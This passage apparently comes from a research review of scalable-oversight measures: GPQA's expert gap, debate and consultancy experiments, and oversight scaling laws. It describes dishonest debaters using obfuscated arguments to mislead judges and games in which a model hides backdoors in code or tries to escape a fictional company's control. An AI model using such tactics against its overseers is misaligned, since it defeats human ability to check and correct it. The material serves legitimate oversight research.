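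But Rein was writing about tests of what AI models know. A chemistry test is valid for that if models that know more chemistry score higher. In an oversight experiment, the gap also has to predict when a judge needs help. Unaided judges from outside the field should accept wrong answers often when the gap is large and rarely when it is small. An effective protocol should also raise their accuracy most where the gap is largest. Without that pattern, GPQA could test chemistry very well and still be a poor guide to where oversight is difficult.

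The QuALITY experiments give this prediction some support. Judges who could skim the story were right about 70% of the time or more without arguments, and debate did not help them. Without access to the story, judges were close to guessing, and debate usually helped. Michael and colleagues give the wider gap as one likely reason that debate helped in their experiment but not in Parrish and colleagues' earlier work. They also mention their longer debates and their judges' ability to ask questions. Khan and colleagues' results make the questions a less likely explanation, since human judges who only read a finished debate did as well as judges who took part. However, the writers, judges and rules all differed between these experiments, and every gap came from access to a text.

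A comparison within a single experiment is less encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* sorts its questions into easy and hard, apparently by whether a model could answer them. Debate beat ordinary consultancy by nine points on both the easy questions (82.5% against 73.5%) and the hard ones (65.7% against 56.7%), so adding an opponent helped no more when the questions were harder. This does not refute the proponents, because difficulty for a model is a different measure from the expert gap.

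A direct test would have new judges from outside the field try questions with large and small expert gaps, both alone and with help. GPQA has only three non-expert answers per question, which is too few to rank individual questions because a single lucky guess changes a question's gap by 33 points. Researchers would have to compare large groups of questions or pay many more people to attempt each one.

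## The case that failing to answer is not failing to judge

Few people can solve a very hard sudoku, but almost anyone can check a solution by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the printed digits are unchanged. Someone who had just spent an hour failing to solve the puzzle could still do this. Some GPQA questions may also be hard for scientists from other fields to answer but easy for them to check, and the gap between expert and non-expert accuracy would not distinguish these questions from the rest.

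How much easier checking is than answering depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who checks a schedule by picking requirements at random. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, checking 20 of them finds the conflict 10% of the time. They also mention Freivalds' test of whether one large table of numbers is the product of two others. The checker multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so it passes five rounds at most 1 time in 32. The test works well because each round uses the whole table, whereas the organiser has to happen to pick the one broken requirement.

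People can also know an answer and still be unable to find the flaw in an argument that contradicts it. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on. Everybody knows that he does overtake it, but few people can explain what is wrong with the argument.

If checking means following an argument for an answer and finding the fault if there is one, the biologist from the ring-closure example might face any of these questions:

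| | She can check an argument | She cannot check an argument |
|---|---|---|
| **She can answer** | Which base pairs with adenine in DNA? | Does Achilles overtake the tortoise? |
| **She cannot answer** | What is the solution to this very hard sudoku? | Is the main theorem of a new 500-page mathematics paper true? |

The expert gap shows only which questions non-experts struggle to answer. GPQA's non-experts tried to answer the questions themselves, so a low score on a question doesn't show whether they could judge someone else's answer to it.

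The results of an oversight experiment depend heavily on whether non-experts can check arguments about questions they can't answer. Non-experts who can only guess at 100 two-option questions would score 50% alone. If they can check the arguments on 40 of the questions and guess on the rest, a debate raises their score to 70%. If they can check only 10, it raises their score to 55%, although the gap between expert and non-expert accuracy is the same in both cases.

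Proponents of the accuracy gap reply that GPQA's non-experts saw the right answer among the options and still failed to recognise it. But a completed sudoku contains everything needed to check it, while a chemistry answer such as "opposite faces" gives a biologist nothing to check. The reply works only if people who fail with bare options also fail when each option comes with an argument. That is an empirical claim, and it could well be true of many questions, because a good debater can make a plausible case for a wrong chemistry answer but not for a sudoku with two sevens in one row.

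### Missing facts and missing skills

Another objection is that GPQA tests narrow specialist knowledge more than reasoning, although AI developers often present it as a reasoning benchmark. Its non-experts were scientists, and a physicist can presumably reason about as well as a chemist. If the physicist fails a question that the chemist gets right, the most likely explanation is that the chemist knows some chemistry the physicist doesn't. By contrast, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the problems in GPQA's Diamond set as demanding "deep, multi-step scientific reasoning", but offers no measurement to support this.

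Most questions probably need some knowledge and some reasoning. The ring-closure question takes very little reasoning for an expert who knows that the outcome alternates with the number of double bonds. The expert only has to count four double bonds and notice that the ends of the chain are arranged in the usual way. Someone who doesn't know the rule would have to derive it from the symmetry of the orbitals, which is hard even for chemists.

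The distinction matters for debate because a debater can supply a missing fact. It can state the rule and name the textbook chapter, and the biologist can then look up the rule, count the double bonds and decide. She needs very little chemistry to do this, which makes the exercise much like a hidden-passage task with the textbook as the passage.

A debater can't supply a missing skill the way they can supply a missing fact. Suppose the question depends on whether a faint bump in a measured spectrum is a real signal or noise. A chemist who has looked at thousands of spectra might see the answer at once. A debater could describe what the chemist sees, but a biologist judging the debate would have to take the description on trust, and the opposing debater could describe the same bump differently. Success with judges who lack only a fact would therefore be weak evidence that debate helps judges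 who lack a skill.

Proponents answer that the non-experts had enough time and web access to look up missing facts. If they had lacked only one findable fact, they should have done better.

This is a good reply, but it treats finding a fact and confirming it as equally hard. The biologist doesn't know that the number of double bonds matters, so it doesn't occur to her to search for a rule about it. Once a debater has named the rule, she can confirm it in two minutes. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether non-experts mostly lack the facts or the skills to answer GPQA's questions, by giving new non-experts the relevant textbook pages with no argument attached. If their scores rose close to the experts', the gap would mostly reflect facts that were hard to find.

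### Flaws that neither side can find

Experts and non-experts are both human, which limits what the gap in their accuracy can show. Each GPQA question came with an explanation by its writer, so at least one person could follow the reasoning. But an AI system might reach a correct answer for reasons that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument can be short in a form that an AI system could judge, but too long for the system to feasibly write out in steps that a person could judge.

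Irving and colleagues had hoped that debate would avoid this difficulty. Two debaters would break a huge argument into smaller claims, then keep dividing one disputed claim until they reached something a person could settle. The judge would see only one path through the argument, and the honest debater would steer it towards the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report experiments in which people debated physics problems. To ensure that the judges were attentive and would find the problems hard, they recruited people online and kept those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question. GPQA similarly relies on capable people who fail its questions. New rules dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through. But dishonest debaters could still make what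 Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, which both sides knew contained a mistake that neither could locate.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has publicly identified. A standard test quickly proves that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, then picks a number *X* and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no factor below *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but can't say which without making progress on a problem whose difficulty protects much of the world's encrypted data.

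The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range. After ten rounds there are 1,024 ranges, and the smaller of the two primes lies in only one of them. If the debate follows only one range from each division, the judge will almost certainly end up at a range where the dishonest claim is true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The dishonest debater repeatedly assumed a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then argued from it. After enough repetitions, the debater either was defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

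The honest arguments were also long. Two examples had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about individual claims, which is difficult for someone who missed an easy physics question. If an argument needs 30 independent steps to be right and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is 74% certain. At 97% per step, it falls to 40%.

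A high expert score does not show that experts can explain their answers in a way non-experts could check. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90% confident in many more situations than those in which the expert could write out an argument that a layperson could verify. For example, an expert may trust a concept because of long experience with it. Two questions could therefore have the same gap between expert and non-expert accuracy even if one has a one-paragraph explanation that a non-expert could use and the other has none.

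Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which nobody has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches one that a person judges. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if it is wrong.

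Suppose a dishonest prover has put one false claim among ten, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick one level down, the error shrinks to one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake from both itself and the estimator.

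An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims leave the conclusion mostly intact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this with a number ρ:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is an upper limit on the chance that each smaller claim is wrong. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority. If each favourable study had a 25% chance of being wrong, then in the worst case some quarter of them would always be wrong and the conclusion would always change, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each could mean that at least one is always wrong.

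The proof guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels and the final human judgement is worth up to 1. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so the guaranteed reward for honesty becomes very small as arguments get more fragile. The original proof also defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's present co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

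False arguments lose on average under these rules even when they are unstable. But a true answer also loses if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable, because the rules cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones. Barnes and Christiano had been unable to draw this distinction either, so the new protocol makes their problem less dangerous without fully solving it. How much this limits the protocol in practice depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and law. Five years earlier, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that were short or robust enough to verify.

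Defenders of the expert gap have two replies to the wider objection, one of which starts from the purpose of oversight. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about using debate, Samuel Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct. If that is the goal, the method is not meant to handle arguments that no human can follow, and the biologist who comes to understand some chemistry is the right case to study. This reply is partly a choice of goal, but it also relies on the empirical assumption that people can understand enough useful answers this well.

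They can also say that a protocol that cannot bring a biologist up to a chemist's level is unlikely to take anyone beyond it. GPQA could then expose bad protocols even if it could never prove that a good one would work on superhuman arguments. This assumes that larger gaps are harder to bridge than smaller ones, which is plausible but is an empirical claim. It also weakens the original claim, since passing the test would no longer show that a protocol works where it is most needed.

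### Asking people and models to find the error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides question sets that test checking directly. Each contains worked solutions or arguments, some correct and some flawed, with experts' notes on the errors. The person or model being tested has to say whether the reasoning is flawed and, in most sets, identify the error.

The five datasets include Adversarial MedQA, which has 319 medical exam questions with long answers by GPT-4, four-fifths of them wrong according to the answer key. Modified TheoremQA has 95 questions on mathematics, science and finance. GPT-4 inserted mistakes into expert solutions to these questions, and the researchers then reviewed and revised the results. Python650 has 648 programming problems, half of them paired with a program in which GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug, and arguments about whether each program works.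 CELS covers surgery, US law and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. It has 452 AI-written arguments, and at least two experts reviewed each sentence.

GPQA Diamond Plus matters most here because it covers 191 of the 198 Diamond questions. GPT-4 drafted a correct and a flawed solution for each question, and experts, most of them with doctorates in a relevant field, checked both. They rewrote or modified the flawed solution in 165 cases and accepted it unchanged in 33 (including seven questions later set aside). Their instructions were to make the mistake subtle enough to fool someone with limited scientific training, even one with time to search the web. The flawed solution also had to contain a clear first error that other experts would agree on.

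Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a later version of the paper. Another AI model decided whether each description of an error matched the experts' notes:

| Dataset | Human experts who identified the error | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 34% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | no human score | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | no human score | 87% |
| Python650, arguments about programs | 60% | 77% |
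| CELS, surgery | 85% | 82% |
| CELS, law | 59% | 82% |
| CELS, Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The medical result shows that relevant training does not guarantee the ability to check answers. A single clinician accepted 92% of the correct solutions but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. While the dataset was being built, the main clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149 questions. The researchers then told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on such questions, and the main clinician agreed with it on 58% of the rest. The questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and some of the official answers may be wrong. Even so, clinicians who could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes per question often accepted fluent wrong answers.

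Rejecting a flawed solution is also easier than finding its flaw. In the 2025 tests on GPQA Diamond Plus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but identified the right error in only 53%. It also rejected 62% of the correct solutions, so much of its apparent skill was a general tendency to reject solutions. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions and identified the error in 41%. A debate experiment that records only the judge's verdict would give full marks to a judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason, even though the same reason may later lead her to reject a right answer.

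Even the best model's 69% is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Recchia and colleagues estimated an achievable score by giving OpenAI's o3 both solutions, labelled correct and incorrect. Its description of the first error matched the experts' in 79% of cases. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about where the reasoning first goes wrong, which experts might also dispute.

Researchers would need scores from both experts and non-experts on these solutions to calculate a gap in checking ability, as GPQA did for answering. The human baselines that Recchia and colleagues report come from experts, and GPQA Diamond Plus has no human baselines. The dataset has the right materials for placing GPQA's questions in the left or right column of the table, but not the human results.

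While the flawed solutions were being written, the researchers changed the answer options on 19 questions, most often because an expert could not write a convincing argument for any of the existing wrong options. The original non-experts had mostly failed these questions, but without a convincing argument for a wrong option, a judge who could not answer them might still have judged them well. For the great majority of questions, however, the experts did write an argument that they thought could fool a non-expert with a search engine. This gives some support to the expert gap as a measure of difficulty, provided that non-experts really are fooled.

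## The case for measuring the gap between the AI system and its judge

The gap between expert and non-expert accuracy on GPQA is still the 31 points measured in 2023, but supervising an AI system on the benchmark's questions has become much harder. A physicist judging GPT-4's chemistry answers in 2023 was judging a system that did little better than she would have. With the same knowledge of chemistry, she would now be judging a much stronger system, since the best models score roughly 60 points higher on the Diamond set than non-experts scored on the unfiltered questions.

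Changing the judge also changes how hard the task is, since a chemist could check many of the same answers in minutes. On this view, difficulty depends on which AI system is paired with which judge.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder to detect, according to *Variation in Verification* (2025), which examines language models checking other models' solutions. The expert gap cannot reflect this, because GPQA's non-experts saw four answer options but no solutions.

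### Comparing how well each answers alone

The simplest replacement keeps the form of the expert gap and changes the participants:

answering gap = AI system's accuracy − judge's accuracy

The AI system and the judge both answer the same questions directly. Kenton and colleagues relied on this kind of gap when they used weaker language models as judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap part of a formal model, in which each participant has a single capability number that determines how often it answers correctly alone. The model's weaker condition requires the judge to be less capable than the better of two AI systems, and its stronger condition requires the judge to be less capable than both.

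They use the model to compare debate with a protocol in which the two systems may change their minds. If both systems assess their own confidence reasonably well, the second protocol does at least as well as debate whenever the judge's capability is below some level. So the choice between protocols can depend on how the judge compares with the systems, and comparing chemists with physicists can't measure that.

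The answering gap is also quick to measure, since two models can be run on the same test in an afternoon. But it shares the weakness that the sudoku example showed in the expert gap, because it measures how well the judge answers questions when the judge's job is to check answers. Jiang and colleagues assume that a judge who answers better alone is never worse at choosing between two disputed answers.

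### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest of the same kind. The overseer, or Guard, tries to stop the system it oversees, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They played language models against each other in both roles and gave each model two ratings per game, because a model may be better at catching deception than at deceiving. The Guard's chance of winning is:

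*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G) / 400))

*E*_H and *E*_G are the Houdini's and the Guard's ratings. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower.

They then relate a model's rating in a game, *E*, to its general ability, *g*. For general ability they use scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The relation has three parts:

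- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is at or below *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is at or above *g*₂

Below *g*₁, a model is too weak to play the game. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each point of general ability adds α points to its rating. Above *g*₂, extra ability no longer helps, just as it wouldn't help a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a counting game where players take turns adding one to four and whoever reaches 21 wins. Ratings stopped rising once models had discovered the winning strategy, which is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 and 16.

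They applied the method to four games that resemble oversight:

| Game | Guard's task | Ratings as general ability rises | Predicted success across 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks between two debaters | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Both rise, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
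| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are for a chain of oversight in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain covers 400 points of general ability. The chain succeeds only if every step does. If the two roles are equally easy and ratings rise one for one with general ability, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. Splitting the distance therefore lowers the success rate in this case, but shorter steps help when the game favours the Guard. The table gives the result for the best number of steps in each game.

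Debate's 51.7% is much the highest of the four figures, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other three games, a player acting at random almost never wins. All four figures are also extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 Chatbot Arena points apart, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

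The slopes also partly reflect growing skill at programming rather than at deception. Stronger models did better at sabotage mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice.

The ratings support the case against a fixed human gap, but they also show that the general abilities of the AI system and its judge don't determine difficulty on their own. The same 400-point gap leads to different predictions in different games. Even within Debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability on three question sets but stayed mostly flat on BoolQ, a fourth set made up of yes-or-no questions. The gap between two models therefore has to be measured on the task in question.

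### Whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after a system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that she gives the wrong answer after a system has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A positive difference means that a system trying to persuade the judge does better by being honest.

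A judge can score well on ordinary accuracy by agreeing every time, as in the earlier example of open consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so a judge who always believed it would be over 90% accurate. That judge's agent score difference would be zero (log 1 − log 1).

They object to consultancy as a baseline for a related reason. When the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer, a win for debate shows only that hearing both sides beats hearing one side that is wrong half the time. This is useful to know, but it doesn't help identify the best protocol. Open consultancy doesn't force the consultant to lie, but its results depend on how truthful current models are, and future systems may behave differently. The agent score difference uses both the honest and the dishonest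 case, so it doesn't require an assumption about which one the consultant would choose.

The same measure works for direct answering. A judge who hears no argument still favours one answer, and a system rewarded for her approval does best to argue for whatever she already believes. A low score for direct answering therefore means her existing beliefs give a system little incentive to be honest. In a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge on her beliefs, because she reads the same transcript whichever side counts as the system under test.

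Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The persuaders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They calculated the results with squared errors instead of logarithms, which avoids infinite scores and gives a scale from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
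|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Consultancy did far worse than leaving the judge alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the chance to ask questions made GPT-4o mini easier to manipulate, since a single argument did little harm. The consultants also received different instructions than the other persuaders did, which could explain part of the difference.

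Debate scored highest, but only slightly above direct answering. Converted back into probabilities, the scores show the judge assigning about 81% to the correct answer when working alone and about 85% after a debate with simultaneous speeches. Most of these problems were evidently easy for GPT-4o mini, so the experiment demonstrates the measure more than it tests oversight, and the researchers present it as a demonstration.

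### Five pairings of debater and judge

A measure of difficulty should predict when a protocol will help. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, without hiding any information from the judge. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote and defended a solution. A second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. They compared this debate protocol with open consultancy, in which the proposer acted as consultant and there was no critic.

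Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The other two worked on the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and produce the next grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves all 100 solutions, of which 80 are correct, has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.44. The last column below gives the gain in hundredths, with 95% confidence intervals.

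| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Answering gap | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
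| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

Debate helped in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, where a gain of up to three to five points could have gone undetected. The answering gap did not reliably predict where debate would help. Debate helped in the two pairings with the largest gaps, but it produced no detectable gain in the code pairing with the largest gap, and it helped in only one of two pairings with nearly identical gaps. The judge's ability was no better a predictor, because debate helped the strongest judge and the two weakest but not the two in between.

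What did separate the pairings was how much better the critic was than the judge at classifying solutions. For the judge, this means labelling the proposer's solution without reading any arguments. The following percentages come from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report:

| Debater and judge | Critic classifies correctly | Judge classifies correctly | Classifying gap |
|---|---|---|---|
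| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 89.4% | 78.3% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 76.4% | 74.9% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 79.8% | 83.3% | −3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 75.8% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.1% | 63.0% | 15.1 |

The second row shows that two models can differ much more at solving problems than at classifying solutions. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65.2% of the programming problems and Qwen3-4B solved 52.0%, a gap of 13.2 points. When both classified finished programs as right or wrong, they scored 76.4% and 74.9%, and the gap in macro-F1 was only 0.7 points. The stronger model, as critic, could therefore add very little to the judge's own assessment.

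Each debater was also better at classifying solutions than at producing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models checking their own steps in difficult mathematics, and suggests that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks. But the debaters had this advantage in all five pairings, so it could not explain why debate helped in only three.

A second condition was whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues had reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one debate the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program treated zero as a special case, which it did not, and approved it with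 99% confidence. (Claude Opus reviewed the transcripts and no person checked its labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

The best evidence that the judge matters comes from an experiment in which Elasky and colleagues kept the questions and debates of the first pairing but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The two judges did about equally well after debates, but the stronger judge did much better with consultancy. An expert gap would have been identical in the two experiments because the questions were the same.

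The gain also halved, to 7.3 points, when the original judge received simpler instructions. The two models and the questions were again the same, which makes it harder to justify assigning a fixed difficulty to a pair of models.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law, and that they cannot cleanly separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in ability. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the two unsuccessful pairings below the other three. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a good critic were paired with a judge that did not check.

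Part of the prediction may also be true almost by definition. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so an experimenter could have got about the same accuracy by ignoring the judge and accepting the critic's opinion. The judge is useful only if it can resist a critic that is wrong or dishonest, and nobody in this experiment told the critic to lie. The agent score difference at least addresses dishonesty, although the lies it uses come from models instructed to lie.

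### What the expert gap's defenders can reply

One objection is that these measures mostly need answers that somebody can check. An experimenter can't compute the agent score difference without knowing which answer is true, or the classifying gap without knowing which solutions are correct. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks that a program can grade. They left out mathematics after trial debates in which the final number was right but the critic had accepted a crucial step without checking it. GPQA also needs an answer key, but paid experts supplied one for questions that no program can grade.

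The measures also go out of date quickly. None of the 14 models that Engels and colleagues rated in early 2025 appears among the five pairings a year later. Advocates can fairly say that oversight becomes harder when a better model comes out, so a good measure should change. But a researcher who wants to know whether protocols have improved since 2023 needs a stable measure, and human scores are more stable, provided participants work under the same conditions.

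The most serious objection is that every judge in these experiments was a language model, whereas the expert gap, despite its faults, is measured on people. GPT-4o mini was trained on a great deal of chemistry but makes careless mistakes, while a biologist who has read little chemistry may reason carefully about what she finds. A protocol that corrects the model's mistakes may do nothing for the biologist's lack of knowledge.

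Researchers could measure a pairing that includes a person, for example by asking biologists to label an AI system's chemistry answers without help and comparing their accuracy with that of an AI critic on the same answers. At 20 minutes per answer, one biologist would need about 67 hours to label 200 answers. The biologist would have to start again for each new model, because it would write new answers with different mistakes.

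## Wrong answer keys and the score ceiling

An experimenter who scores biologists' verdicts on chemistry answers needs a correct answer key. But when a chemist disagrees with the key to a graduate chemistry question, either the chemist or the question's writer may be wrong. Scientists from other fields can't settle the disagreement, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that those scientists get wrong.

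Recchia and colleagues left 97 of their 319 medical questions out of their results. On these questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered gave the keyed answer, and the researchers could not tell whether both clinicians had made a mistake, the key was wrong, or British and American doctors would treat the patient differently.

Choosing questions because capable systems fail them makes wrong keys more common, since a system that answers correctly will be marked wrong on any question whose key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and an AI model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and matches the wrong keys 10% of the time. Out of 100 questions, it fails 19 of the 95 sound ones and 4.5 of the 5 faulty ones, so about 19% of the questions kept have wrong keys. Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions in this way. GPQA's expert validation makes wrong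 keys less common, because two chemists working separately will seldom both choose a wrong answer.

### How many of GPQA's keys are wrong

Rein used the validators' answers to estimate how many of GPQA's questions might be faulty. They agreed with the key 65% of the time on the unfiltered questions, which leaves up to 35% in doubt. In a quarter of the disagreements, however, the validator admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as support for the key gives the expert agreement:

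expert agreement = 0.65 + (0.25 × 0.35) ≈ 0.74

Rein treats this figure as a score ceiling. If AI models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match faulty keys, a rise from 60% to 70% on the unfiltered set shows more scientific knowledge, but a rise from 80% to 90% may not. The true share of correct keys could be higher than 74%, because some validators presumably made mistakes they never noticed. It could also be lower, because others may have reached the writer's answer by luck or by the same faulty reasoning.

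For the Diamond set, Rein puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%. It would be 100% if experts never agreed with a wrong answer key. He thinks such agreement is rare but calls this an intuition, because checking it would require writers and validators to discuss each question.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Take the worst case, in which 26% of the unfiltered keys are wrong, and keep only questions where both validators chose the keyed answer. If a validator facing a wrong key picks it one time in four, as in a blind guess, about 3% of the remaining keys are wrong. If validators tend to share the writer's misconception and pick the wrong key half the time, the figure is 15%. (Both results assume that the sound questions are equally hard and that the two validators make their mistakes independently.)

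A question can also be badly flawed and still have the right answer in its key. The example that prompted Rein's defence of GPQA is about a depolarising channel, a standard description of how noise damages a quantum state. The question gives the channel's Kraus operators, which describe the noise mathematically, and asks for the resulting state. It refers to the Kraus operators of a state, but only channels have them. Rein says one of the given formulas was also wrong.

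The first validator to try the question answered incorrectly, then called this a careless mistake and said he liked the question. A physicist who later contacted Rein could still tell that the keyed answer was right from two general requirements. The output must be linear in the input state, and the operators must satisfy a completeness condition, which keeps the total probability at 1.

A flaw like this does little harm in a test of AI models, but it could matter in a debate. The debater defending a wrong answer can point out that the question misuses a term and gives a wrong formula. A biologist might reasonably take this as a sign that the keyed answer is unreliable too.

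Recchia and colleagues came closest to a fresh expert check of the Diamond set. While preparing their worked solutions, they marked seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the original writers. For several of these, one of GPQA's own validators had already expressed doubt. The true share of faulty questions could be higher, because the new experts reviewed solutions based on the writers' explanations instead of answering the questions blind, and experts who read a plausible explanation may accept an answer they would not have reached alone.

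OpenAI's recruits answered the Diamond questions and scored just under 70%. That score alone would allow for wrong keys on as many as 30% of the questions. But most of the recruits' disagreements with the key were probably their own mistakes, since AI models now agree with the key far more often than the recruits did.

### Finding suspect questions from the pattern of answers

Paying new experts to answer every question in every benchmark would be very expensive, so some researchers use AI models' answers to decide which questions to give to experts. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If a single number captures a model's ability, models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other question correctly. They treat a question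 that breaks this pattern as suspect.

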